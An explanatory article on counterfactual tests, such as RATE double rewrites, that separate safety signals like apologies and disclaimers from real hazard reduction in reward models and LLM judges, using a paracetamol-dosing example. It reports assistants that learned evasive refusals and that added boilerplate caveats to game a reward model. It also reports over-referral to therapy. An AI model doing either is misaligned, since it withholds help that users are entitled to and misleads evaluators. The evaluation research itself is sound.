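# Counterfactual Tests That Separate Safety Signals from Real Hazard Reduction

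## Safety signals, protective information and hazard

A counterfactual test of a safety score changes only one thing in an AI assistant's answer and measures how far the score moves. Researchers run such tests because an answer can look safer when it contains less that might hurt someone, but also when it gives the same advice with an apology and a disclaimer added. When a developer reports that a new model scores higher on safety, readers can't tell from the score alone which of these changes happened.

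A safety signal is wording that marks an answer as cautious without changing what the reader can do with it, such as an apology or a generic disclaimer. Hazard is the harm that the usable content of an answer could lead to, whatever wording surrounds it. The scorer, which assigns the score, may be a human rater, a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model. Developers train a reward model to predict raters' choices, then use it to train other models or select their answers.

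### From comparisons to a reward

Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they collect comparisons between answers. The best-documented early example comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two possible responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the "red-teaming" task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which left the other as the safer one. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

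The next step turns these choices into a number. A reward model (Anthropic's name for it is "preference model") reads a conversation with a response and outputs a score r. Training adjusts the model until the gap between two scores predicts which response a worker would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that workers are equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will prefer A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. In the last step, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A small penalty discourages the assistant from drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains the assistant directly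 on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the comparisons still determine which answers are rewarded.

The reward model's training formula has no term for harm. It uses only which response won, so any feature that predicts the winner can raise a response's score. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links because the links looked like evidence.

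Something similar seems to have happened with caution. The same researchers judged that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good score on a red-teaming prompt. Some of their earlier models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts in the same data, and that this had likely taught the preference models to reward evasiveness too.

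Anthropic also changed the instructions for the new comparisons, telling workers to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one whenever both were equally harmless. The measured harmlessness gap between a model trained only for helpfulness and a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than before. Because Anthropic had also moved the tests to a different supplier of workers, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the new instruction, or how much of the old gap reflected a preference for evasive style.

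*Constitutional AI* is mainly about replacing human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that follows written principles. This did not solve the problem. When Bai and colleagues trained an assistant too long against the resulting reward, it could start adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts. This boilerplate does not change the hazard of the rest of the answer.

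### Why the data cannot tell an apology from safety

Assistants commonly apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so most safe answers in a dataset may begin with an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) state in *Safer or Luckier?* that if 80% of the safe answers contain an apology, high agreement between a language-model judge and human raters cannot show whether the judge recognises safety or only associates it with apologies.

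A scorer that does not measure harm can still agree closely with the human labels. Suppose that 80% of safe answers apologise, as above, and that 5% of unsafe answers do too, a figure assumed for illustration, independently of the other answer in the pair. The scorer picks the answer that contains an apology and chooses at random when both or neither do. It is right in the 76% of pairs where only the safe answer apologises, wrong in the 1% where only the unsafe answer does, and right half the time in the remaining 23%. It therefore agrees with the human labels 87.5% of the time, which anyone validating it on this dataset would probably consider a good result.

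The obvious reply is to collect more data. It doesn't help if the new data look like the old. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this for a simplified class of models in which the score is a weighted sum of features. Applied to the present case, with one feature for how harmless the content is and one for the apology, the gap between two answers is

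score gap = (weight on harmless content × difference in harmless content) + (weight on apology × difference in apology)

Training rewards a larger gap in favour of the winner, and either the apology term or the content term can widen it. The apology term can gain weight because winners contain more apologies on average, or because differences in apology correlate with differences in content and so pick up some of their predictive power. Both effects depend on the distribution of pairs, so a larger sample from the same distribution does not remove them.

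In a follow-up experiment, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, used a signal that plainly had nothing to do with safety. They took pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels, and kept pairs with exactly one safe answer. They then added between zero and eight small blue diamond emojis to each answer, giving the safe answer more of them in nearly every pair. By design, counting diamonds would pick the safe answer 97.5% of the time. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 of these comparisons with DPO. On new pairs with the same pattern, it ranked the safe answer higher 96.1% of the time. When the answer with more diamonds was chosen at random, accuracy fell to 71.1%, even though the wording of the answers was the same in both tests.

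The model's 71.1% accuracy was well above chance, so it had learned something about safety, but less than it could have learned from the data. The researchers next added 2,000 "ties", each consisting of a safe answer with its diamonds and the same answer without them. Each version was the winner equally often. A tie contains no information about which answers are safe, but training from scratch with the ties still raised accuracy on the coin-toss pairs to 84.0%. Apparently, the diamonds had kept the model from learning some of what it could about safety. The model was tiny, and the experimenters set the correlation between diamonds and safety by hand. Real apologies track safety less closely than the diamonds did and carry more meaning. The size of the effect won't carry over to real data, though the mechanism plausibly does.

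Accuracy is a poor check because a scorer can become more accurate without relying less on the diamonds. When Moya and colleagues continued training the old model on the ties instead of starting afresh, accuracy on the coin-toss pairs rose from 71.1% to 81.7%. But the average squared change in score from deleting the diamonds did not fall. It was 20.69 before and 24.65 after, compared with 0.70 for the model trained from scratch. Detecting this reliance requires deleting the diamonds and measuring the change in score.

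### The parts of an answer about paracetamol

Unlike diamonds, apologies come mixed with wording that does protect people. An everyday example helps separate the two. Someone with toothache asks an assistant how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) to take.

An answer can be checked against official figures. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, last reviewed in March 2026, lists toothache among the drug's uses. One dose is one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Adults should avoid other medicines that contain paracetamol, such as some cold and flu remedies, and should not take it for more than three days unless a doctor tells them to. People under 50 kg may need less. Too much can damage the liver. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the same daily maximum, 4,000 mg.

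An answer to the toothache question can contain four things, which a test has to keep separate.

| Part of the answer | Example | What it changes for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The dose stated | "One or two 500 mg tablets, at least four hours apart", or a dangerously high figure | How much the reader takes |
| Protective information | "No more than eight tablets in 24 hours, and nothing else that contains paracetamol" | Lowers the risk, if the reader follows it |
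| A generic disclaimer | "I am not a doctor" | Nothing about the dose |
| A refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice" | Leaves the reader without a dose and without a limit |

An answer that gives the correct dose and interval but omits the daily maximum can still lead to an overdose. A reader could follow it and take two tablets every four hours around the clock, which adds up to twelve tablets a day, or 6,000 mg, 50% over the limit. A scorer that gives more points to an answer that includes the maximum is therefore rewarding a real reduction in hazard.

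One complete answer might give the right dose, the daily maximum and the warning about cold remedies, with no safety signals. Another might open with sympathy, a disclosure that it comes from an AI and a reminder that it is no substitute for professional advice, but then recommend four tablets every four hours, which is three times the daily limit. Any good scorer ranks the first answer higher, but a scorer trained on the apologetic dataset above may well fail to do so.

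Refusal is the hardest part to classify because it combines withholding information, here the dose, with the wording used to decline. An answer with no usable content has no hazard in the sense defined above, so a refusal is a real improvement over recommending an overdose. It is no improvement over giving the correct dose, because the person still has toothache, quite possibly has a packet of tablets, and hasn't been told how much to take. The wording can also appear when nothing is withheld. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant constructed answers that begin by saying that a chatbot cannot respond to the request and then supply the requested misinformation in full. (The tests on language-model judges cover how judges reacted to these answers.) A test that treats every "I can't" as a refusal would classify them as safe.

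### Deciding in advance what counts as a signal

A warning can be protective information or only a safety signal. "Do not combine this with cold remedies that contain paracetamol" identifies a specific mistake and how to avoid it, while "Please be careful with any medication" shows concern but adds no information. As a rough test, a warning is probably a signal if it could be used unchanged in an answer about mortgages or mushrooms.

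But the rough test has hard cases. The NHS page tells readers to always check the packet or leaflet. That sentence would fit under any question about any medicine, but it is also good advice, since a reader who follows it can find the limit there. The NHS advice on toothache mentions that a pharmacist can advise on painkillers. Someone who deleted "boilerplate" with a list of stock phrases might well strip both sentences out of an official health page. However, early Anthropic models attached advice to seek professional help to every complaint, however small. Such advice can be protective when it comes with a condition ("if you have taken more than the packet says, call 111"), but it can be empty when it is added to every answer. Whether readers act on either kind of warning is an empirical question that classifying the phrases can't answer.

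This is why testers have to classify each phrase in advance as either a safety signal or protective information. Suppose a reward model scores an answer half a point higher when someone adds "always check the leaflet". If nobody has classified the phrase beforehand, a critic can call the increase a bias towards stock caveats, and the developer can call it a proper reward for protective information.

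A scorer's instructions sometimes count safety signals as part of harmlessness. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the prompt for the harmlessness judge includes the question of whether a response gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". A judge that follows this instruction should mark down a correct paracetamol dose given without modest phrasing. This is not an error under the prompt's definition of "harmless". Calling it one requires a separate definition of hazard, written down before the responses are scored.

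Once the phrases are sorted, two quantities can be measured. The first is how much a safety signal alone changes the score, which can be tested by adding "I am not a doctor" to the correct paracetamol answer and changing nothing else. Saying exactly what the average of such changes estimates takes some causal reasoning. The second is how much of a harmlessness gain, meaning a rise in measured safety from one version of a model to the next, remains once the signals no longer contribute to it. The first quantity does not determine the second. A scorer that strongly favors disclaimers can still compare two versions fairly, provided that both use them equally often and their scores rise by the same amount for them. If the newer version only adds more disclaimers, the same scorer will rate it as safer even when it recommends the same overdose.

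## Estimating what a signal is worth to a scorer

Scoring one paracetamol answer with and without "I am not a doctor" shows how much the phrase changes that answer's score. A developer needs the average change over many answers, and that average depends on which answers are included and what else changes when the phrase is added or removed.

### The signal effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, defined this quantity for reward models as an average treatment effect (ATE), the term that statisticians use for the average benefit of a medical treatment. For a safety signal, it is

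signal effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

X is a prompt. Y(1) is an answer that contains the signal, and Y(0) is an answer that lacks it but is otherwise identical, including the dose, tone and spelling. R(X, Y(1)) is the score that the scorer R gives the version with the signal. E is the average over all the prompts and answers under study. A signal effect of 0.5 means that the signal raises the score by half a point on average.

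Any real answer either has the signal or lacks it, so one of the two versions is always missing. In medicine, the missing version can never be observed, because a patient who has had an operation can't also not have had it. With text, someone can write the missing version and score it. But the new version must differ from the original only in the signal, and ensuring this is most of the difficulty.

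Testers can measure a signal's effect on the score in two groups of answers. If they remove the signal from answers that have it, the average drop in score is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). If they add the signal to answers that lack it, the average rise is the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU). The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of the ATT and the ATU, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

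The ATT and the ATU differ when a signal raises the score more in some answers than in others and assistants don't add it at random. Suppose a scorer gives extra points for "I am not a doctor" below a dosage but none below a recipe. Because assistants mostly attach medical disclaimers to medical answers, stripping the phrase will mostly affect those answers and show a large effect (the ATT), while adding it will mostly affect recipes and show a small one (the ATU). Both figures are correct, but a developer who plans to delete boilerplate from existing answers needs the ATT, while one who suspects that a new model has started adding disclaimers to answers that previously had none needs the ATU.

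### Why existing answers make a poor comparison

The easiest estimate takes the average score of the answers that already contain a disclaimer and subtracts the average score of the rest, so no answers need editing. This can go badly wrong. In an invented example, a dataset has 50 medical answers and 50 cookery answers, and the medical ones score lower to begin with because they contain more that could hurt someone.

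| Topic | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers without | Score without a disclaimer | Score with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 40 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Cookery | 10 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The disclaimer never lowers a score, even though answers with one average 0.12 points less than answers without one (1.68 versus 1.80). Its average effect is an increase of 0.48 points for the answers that have it (the ATT), 0.12 for those that don't (the ATU), and 0.30 across all answers (the ATE).

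The lecture notes *Potential Outcomes* give a formula for where the error comes from, with π as the share of answers that have the signal:

naive difference = ATE + selection bias + (1 − π) × (ATT − ATU)

Selection bias is the gap that would remain between the two groups if no answer had a disclaimer. The group that actually has disclaimers would then average 1.2 and the other 1.8, a gap of −0.60. The last term is 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. The sum is 0.30 − 0.60 + 0.18 = −0.12, the misleading figure above.

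The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, from Causal Inference: The Mixtape, has a medical example with the same reversal. A perfect doctor gives each of ten cancer patients whichever treatment, surgery or chemotherapy, will let that patient live longer. Across all ten, surgery would add an average of 0.6 years compared with chemotherapy. Yet the patients who have surgery live an average of 0.4 years less than those who have chemotherapy, because the doctor gives chemotherapy to the people who do very well on it.

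The bias can also inflate an effect or make one appear where none exists. Reber and colleagues describe a scorer that is unaffected by sentiment but appears to respond to it because the negative texts in the dataset also have more typos.

Comparing answers to the same prompt would at least avoid comparing medical answers with recipes. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes such a measure but doesn't use it, since answers with a given feature may be too rare to sample. Answers to the same prompt can also differ in more than the feature being tested. For example, of two answers to the toothache question, the one with the disclaimer may also leave out the dose.

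Statistical adjustment is another possible repair. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regresses a judge's reward on a harm score and hand-picked wording features. Cautious phrases went with lower reward in every environment studied, which is unsurprising for a judge that predicts user satisfaction. The paper notes that its coefficients describe only the responses its own models generated. A regression also adjusts only for the features someone thought to measure, out of the many in an answer. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) traces bias in such estimates to text itself, since the same words carry both the feature under test and everything else about the answer. It proposes a statistical correction that removes this overlap.

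### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber and colleagues have a language model write the missing version instead. They told GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos as well. In one case, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. A review full of typos that began "It wsa great to see" scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version began "Great to see", had no typos and scored −5.6. Someone who ignored the corrected typos would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

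The researchers then had GPT-4o put the vowel back. The result began "It was great to see", still had no typos and also scored −5.6. The two clean versions differ by zero, which is surely the right answer. RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, applies this to a whole dataset:

1. Label each answer according to whether it has the signal.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer into the opposite state and leave the rest alone.
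3. Have the model rewrite that rewrite back into the original state.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the signal from the score of the version with it. The original's score plays no part.
5. Average the differences over the answers that began with the signal for the ATT, over those that began without it for the ATU, and over all of them for the ATE.

In an invented example, an answer scores 2.0, including 0.5 for its disclaimer. The rewriter also polishes any text it processes, which adds 0.3 the first time only. Removing the disclaimer therefore gives a score of 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives an effect of 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, less than half the true effect. Using the rewriter again to put the disclaimer back gives 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, because the text is already polished. Comparing the two rewrites gives 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5,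 the true effect.

For an answer that starts without the disclaimer, a single rewrite overestimates the effect instead. The unpolished original scores 1.5 and the polished version with a disclaimer scores 2.3, so the apparent effect is 0.8. If half the answers start with the disclaimer and half without, the errors cancel and the ATE comes out at the correct 0.5 by luck. The tester would also report an ATT of 0.2 and an ATU of 0.8, and might look for a reason the disclaimer affects scores differently in the two groups, when it doesn't.

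Rewriting twice adds little cost. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews in both directions. Wang and colleagues define their test as a comparison between two rewrites of the same answer, but in practice they use the original as the version without the feature. If their rewriting models also polish the text, this inflates every estimate. They used models from three companies, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but not of a tendency that all three share. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on surface features, also compares an original with its edited version. It uses the absolute size of the change in score, so it detects that wording affects the score but not in which direction.

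### When the errors cancel and when they don't

RATE depends on two assumptions. Reber and colleagues divide the features of an answer into the target attribute, features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and incidental features that it may change, such as spelling. They assume that the incidental features of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. In the example, the text must be equally polished whether the rewriter is adding or removing the disclaimer. They also assume that the score is the sum of one part for the incidental features and another for everything else, so polish has the same effect on the score with or without a disclaimer.

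Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions RATE's estimates of the ATT, the ATU and the ATE are correct on average. Their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve it. The proof also requires bounded scores and a random sample that can include both kinds of answer. Subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's leaves the effect of the signal plus any difference due to their incidental features. Those features come from the same distribution in both rewrites, so that difference averages zero. The researchers present the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can give the right answer.

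The assumption about direction is the one most likely to fail for safety signals. Suppose the rewriter also adds "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours" when it puts the disclaimer back, and the scorer gives 0.4 for this limit. The second rewrite now scores 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.7, and the RATE estimate is 2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9. The tester would conclude that the scorer greatly overvalues a disclaimer, when almost half of the measured effect is a proper reward for protective information. If the rewriter does this every time, testing more answers will not remove the error. A language model told to make an answer sound more cautious may well make it more careful too, so it is safer to tell the model to add one fixed sentence.

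Polish could also accumulate across rewrites. If the second rewrite raised the score by another 0.3, the final version would score 2.6 and RATE's estimate would be 0.8, which is too high by as much as the single-rewrite estimate is too low.

Additivity fails if, for instance, the scorer gives 0.5 for a disclaimer in a rough answer but only 0.2 in a polished one. RATE then returns 0.2, which is right for polished text but wrong for the answers in the dataset, the ones the tester wanted to know about.

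The appendix of *RATE* includes a sample in which rewriting an apology to be more positive also changed its content. A user had asked about "task rabbit", and the assistant apologised and said it wasn't sure it understood. GPT-4o, instructed to make the reply more positive, produced one that opens with "Certainly!" and explains what the Task Rabbit service does. The explanation remained when the reply was rewritten to be negative again. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the original 0.077, the positive rewrite 0.108 and the negative rewrite 0.094. The effect of positive sentiment is therefore 0.031 if the positive rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.014 if it is compared with the negative rewrite. More than half of the apparent gain disappears once both versions contain an explanation. The second comparison is fairer, but it measures the effect of sentiment on a reply that answers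 the question, which the original did not do.

### How RATE did when the right answer was known

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on data with a misleading correlation they had planted. They misspelled a growing share of the words in the film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. The effect of an initial vowel on the score from the reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, should have stayed near zero regardless of the typos. As the typos increased, the naive comparison and the single rewrite gave increasingly negative estimates of this effect, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero.

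In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated how much a review's length affects the classifier's verdict. Length should have almost no effect. They used a little over 9,000 reviews and varied the correlation between length and sentiment. At one extreme, half the positive and half the negative reviews were long. At the other, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed greatly with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but became more negative as the correlation grew, and the RATE estimate didn't change.

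The last test used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, to measure the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. Nobody knows the true effect, but it should stay the same when helpful answers become more complex on average. The naive estimate rose with the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and RATE's varied less.

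The typo experiment is the most convincing of the three, but it suits RATE unusually well, because GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it is rewriting and errors shared by both directions cancel. None of the experiments deliberately makes the rewriter's errors depend on direction, and none tests a safety signal. The choice of method does matter in practice, since on several leading reward models the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's.

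Even with the average error removed, any change in wording may shift a scorer's output. Yang, Levy, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that testers should compare a targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words and keeps the meaning. In one of their cases, changing a patient's gender changed a model's answers, but the comparison did not show that the model was especially sensitive to gender. When applied to occupational biographies, the same method did find a clear gender bias. For disclaimers, testers can reword a sentence elsewhere in the answer and check whether the score changes as much as it does when they edit the disclaimer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses an untargeted edit as a similar control when evaluating its own additions and removals.

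Some scorers only pick a winner, without giving a number. For these, the tester can count how often the version with the signal wins, with 50% meaning no effect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this with RATE's double rewrites for five features, none of them a safety signal. Language-model judges chose the more flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Human votes are a reasonable standard for flattery but a doubtful one for disclaimers, because people may like a disclaimer too, even when the answer still recommends an overdose.

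### Varying the hazard as well

A signal effect of 0.5 could be large or trivial, depending on the scorer's scale. Multiplying all of a scorer's scores by ten raises the effect to 5 without changing any rankings. A signal effect of zero doesn't guarantee a good scorer either, since a scorer that gives every answer the same score also has an effect of zero.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, gives a real example. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. The extra length added 0.19, which seems minor until it is compared with the 0.01 that correctness added. This is a single example, chosen to make a point.

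The second figure for safety is the hazard effect, the average rise in score when someone removes the hazardous content and leaves the signals alone. Measuring both effects takes four versions of each answer. For the toothache question, two versions recommend the hazardous dose of four tablets every four hours, and the other two give the correct dose and daily maximum. One version in each pair opens with an apology and "I am not a doctor". The scores below are invented.

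| | Without signal | With signal | Signal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous dose | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct dose | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| **Hazard effect** | 1.0 | 0.4 | |

The signal adds 0.8 to the score of the overdose answer and 0.2 to the score of the correct answer, an average of 0.5. Correcting the dose adds 1.0 when there is no signal and 0.4 when there is one, an average of 0.7.

The formula that turns reward-model scores into predicted choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, makes these gaps easier to read. For a gap of 0.8 it gives

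1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69

So if a rater had to choose between two answers recommending the same overdose, and only one apologised, the model would predict a 69% chance that the rater prefers the one with the apology. If neither answer apologises, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the correct dose to the overdose is 73%. That chance falls to 60% if both answers apologise, and to 55% if only the overdose answer does, because the gap is then 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2.

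The conversion works only for scores on the scale that the formula assumes. The ArmoRM scores printed in the appendix of *RATE* nearly all lie between 0.04 and 0.18, so the formula would turn even the widest gap among them into a preference below 54%. The scale makes that figure low, and ArmoRM may still rank answers quite decisively. Converting an average gap can also give the wrong average preference. If the gap is 2.6 in half the pairs and −1.0 in the other half, the average gap of 0.8 converts to 69%, but the average predicted preference is 60%.

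An answer that recommends an overdose and apologizes outscores a plain correct answer when the signal effect on hazardous answers is larger than the hazard effect without signals. In the table, these effects are 0.8 and 1.0, so the scorer still ranks the correct answer higher, but narrowly. Their ratio is 0.8, meaning that adding an apology raises the overdose answer's score 80% as much as correcting the dose would. The ratio of the average signal effect to the average hazard effect is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The two ratios measure slightly different things, so a tester should choose one before seeing the scores.

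Neither ratio depends on the scorer's units, so either can be used to compare scorers. But both depend on which hazard the tester removes. Correcting a dose of three times the limit should change a score much more than correcting a dose of nine tablets a day, so two scorers should be compared on the same set of edits. When the hazard effect is close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and unstable, and it is better to report the two effects side by side.

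The interaction is the difference between the two signal effects, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The hazard effects give the same figure, 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. The penalty for the overdose shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4 when the apology is present, which suggests that the apology hides some of the hazard from the scorer. But scores may simply flatten out near the top of the scale, so that any addition to a good answer raises the score only slightly. Adding a different improvement to the correct answer would help to tell these explanations apart. If that also raises the score only slightly, the flattening is probably the cause.

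An interaction also makes the ATT and the ATU differ. Suppose that half of a dataset's answers are safe, and that 80% of the safe answers and 5% of the unsafe ones contain an apology, as in the earlier illustration. Most apologies are then in safe answers, where they are worth 0.2, and the ATT is 0.24. Most answers without an apology are hazardous, and the ATU is 0.70. If one team deleted apologies and another added them, they could report effects that differ by a factor of about three for the same scorer and data.

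*RM-Bench* comes close to this design. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, each written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which allows nine comparisons. When the worse answer had the more attractive style, Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models of the time, chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. But the safety questions can't separate a signal from a hazard. For the 284 harmful prompts, the better answer is always a refusal and the worse one contains harmful material, so a scorer that only recognises refusals would get them all right. For another 157 prompts that only sound harmful, the refusal is the worse answer. Those would expose such a scorer, but the wording and the content still change together, because no answer combines an apology with the harmful material.

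*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how leaving out one combination can hide an effect. The experiment put snippets of harmful or safe text into a language model's prompt, with either a neutral instruction or an instruction to imitate them, and recorded how often the model's own answers were misaligned. With harmful sports snippets, the rate was 1.6% under the neutral instruction and 53.9% under the instruction to imitate. With safe snippets, it was zero under both. The interaction is 52.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 39.8 to 64.1. Testing the harmful snippets only with the neutral instruction would have suggested that they hardly matter. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole questions. The same method suits the four versions of a paracetamol answer, whose scores are not independent because they share a prompt.

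RATE's lesson about polishing applies to all four versions, so the tester should put each one through the rewriter, including the one that already exists. Suppose instead that the plain overdose comes straight from an assistant, a rewriter produces the other three, and polish again adds 0.3. The scores in the table would then be 1.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5. The signal effect on the overdose would appear to be 1.1 instead of 0.8, and the hazard effect without signals would appear to be 1.3 instead of 1.0. Even when every version is rewritten, Reber and colleagues' theorem covers only one attribute at a time, and correcting a dose can change more of an answer than deleting an apology does. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* needed a further experiment to rule out length as the explanation, because its safe snippets were only about half as long as the harmful ones.

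## Writing and checking the edited responses

To measure either effect, testers need edited versions of an assistant's answer. They can paste in a fixed phrase, delete phrases on a list, or have a language model rewrite the answer with as few changes as possible. Each method also changes something other than the safety signal.

### Three ways to edit the paracetamol answer

Suppose an assistant has answered the toothache question like this:

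> Take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, with at least four hours between doses. Take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, and avoid anything else that contains paracetamol.

The simplest edit is to add "I am not a doctor." at the start or the end. This leaves every word about the dose unchanged, so the hazard stays the same, and other testers can repeat the edit exactly. But the answer grows from 28 words to 33, and the tone shifts abruptly. If the phrase goes at the start, the answer no longer opens with the dose. Some signals also contradict what follows. When "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice" comes before complete dosing instructions, a scorer may be reacting to the contradiction instead of the apology.

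Deletion works on answers that already contain signals, and real answers often mix these into useful sentences:

> I'm sorry you're in pain. I'm not a doctor, but you can take one or two 500 mg tablets, at least four hours apart. Always check the leaflet, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours.

Suppose the list contains "I'm sorry you're in pain", "I'm not a doctor" and "Always check the leaflet". Deleting only those words leaves one sentence that starts ", but you can take" and another that starts ", and take". A scorer that marks down broken grammar will then overstate the signals' value. Deleting every sentence that contains a listed phrase is worse, because it also removes the dose and the daily maximum, and in this example it leaves nothing. Deletion also shortens the answer and misses any signal that isn't on the list, and it guarantees only that nothing new enters the text.

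A language model can remove the same signals and repair the grammar: "You can take one or two 500 mg tablets, at least four hours apart. Take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." It can also add a disclaimer where an assistant would naturally put one. The result is coherent and keeps roughly the same tone, but the model may also change other parts of the answer. RATE uses a second rewrite to cancel such side effects.

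Wang and colleagues try to prevent unintended changes by instructing the rewriter to make a "minimal, targeted" modification and to leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the edit strictly requires changing them. Their prompt also lists what must stay the same, which by default is only the approximate length and the style and tone. They added factual content to the list when they tested formatting, and whether the answer refuses or complies when they tested invented details. For safety signals, a tester should list doses, limits, specific warnings and refusals by name.

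*RewardExplainer* limits the rewriter in another way. Its pipeline first checks whether a feature applies to the answer, then selects the passage to edit.

### Four checks on a rewrite

Wang and colleagues checked their edits for 17 features in four ways. They first asked whether the feature was present after the edit, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge. These are five of the results:

| Feature to add | Present before | Present after |
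|---|---|---|
| Opens with a stock "As an AI" sentence that claims to be objective and unbiased | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress | 6.0% | 99.9% |
| Affirms that staying vigilant shows responsible scepticism | 33.1% | 99.9% |
| Adds a short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the platform or police | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Uses long bullets or paragraphs instead of short lines suited to TikTok | 29.7% | 77.3% |

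The stock phrases went in almost every time, and the vaguer stylistic change often failed. Failures matter because they shrink the estimate. If the edit affects the score only through the feature, and the feature is worth the same everywhere, then

measured effect = (share present after − share present before) × true effect

For the TikTok feature, the difference in shares is 47.6 percentage points, so a true effect of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.24. For the "As an AI" opening, the measured effect would be almost the same as the true effect. The effect of medical disclaimers could be underestimated more than that of the opening, since many medical answers already have a disclaimer. A tester can avoid this by starting from answers without a disclaimer or by removing any disclaimer first. Removal needs its own presence check, which Wang and colleagues did not run because they mostly used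 the original answer as the version without the feature.

The researchers next compared three rewriting models. For each pair of models, the score changes were positively correlated across answers. But two models' results can correlate perfectly even if one always polishes the text and so adds 0.3 to the score. Comparing the whole distribution of score changes reveals this kind of constant error. The researchers plotted such comparisons for four of the features, and most were reasonably close. Their rule for accepting a bias doubles the second-smallest of the three p-values, so a finding needs support from at least two rewriters.

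The third check used a rubric to score each edit from 1 to 10 for unnecessary changes. A 10 means the two versions differ only in the feature, a 6 or 7 allows one or two small unneeded changes, and a 1 means the edit failed. The vast majority of edits got a 9 or 10. GPT-5-mini also did this grading, although it was one of the three rewriters. *RewardExplainer* has the same overlap but adds a second grader, GPT-4.1-mini. A bigger problem for safety work is that the score depends on how extensive the changes are. An unneeded change to the number in a dose may barely lower the score, even though it might be the only change that matters.

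Finally, a language model compared original and rewritten answers and guessed which feature the edit had added. Another model rated how close each guess was, and most were essentially right. This check is good at finding an obvious side effect, since the first model would probably name it instead of the intended feature. It's much less likely to reveal a small change next to an obvious one, such as a different tablet count below a new disclaimer.

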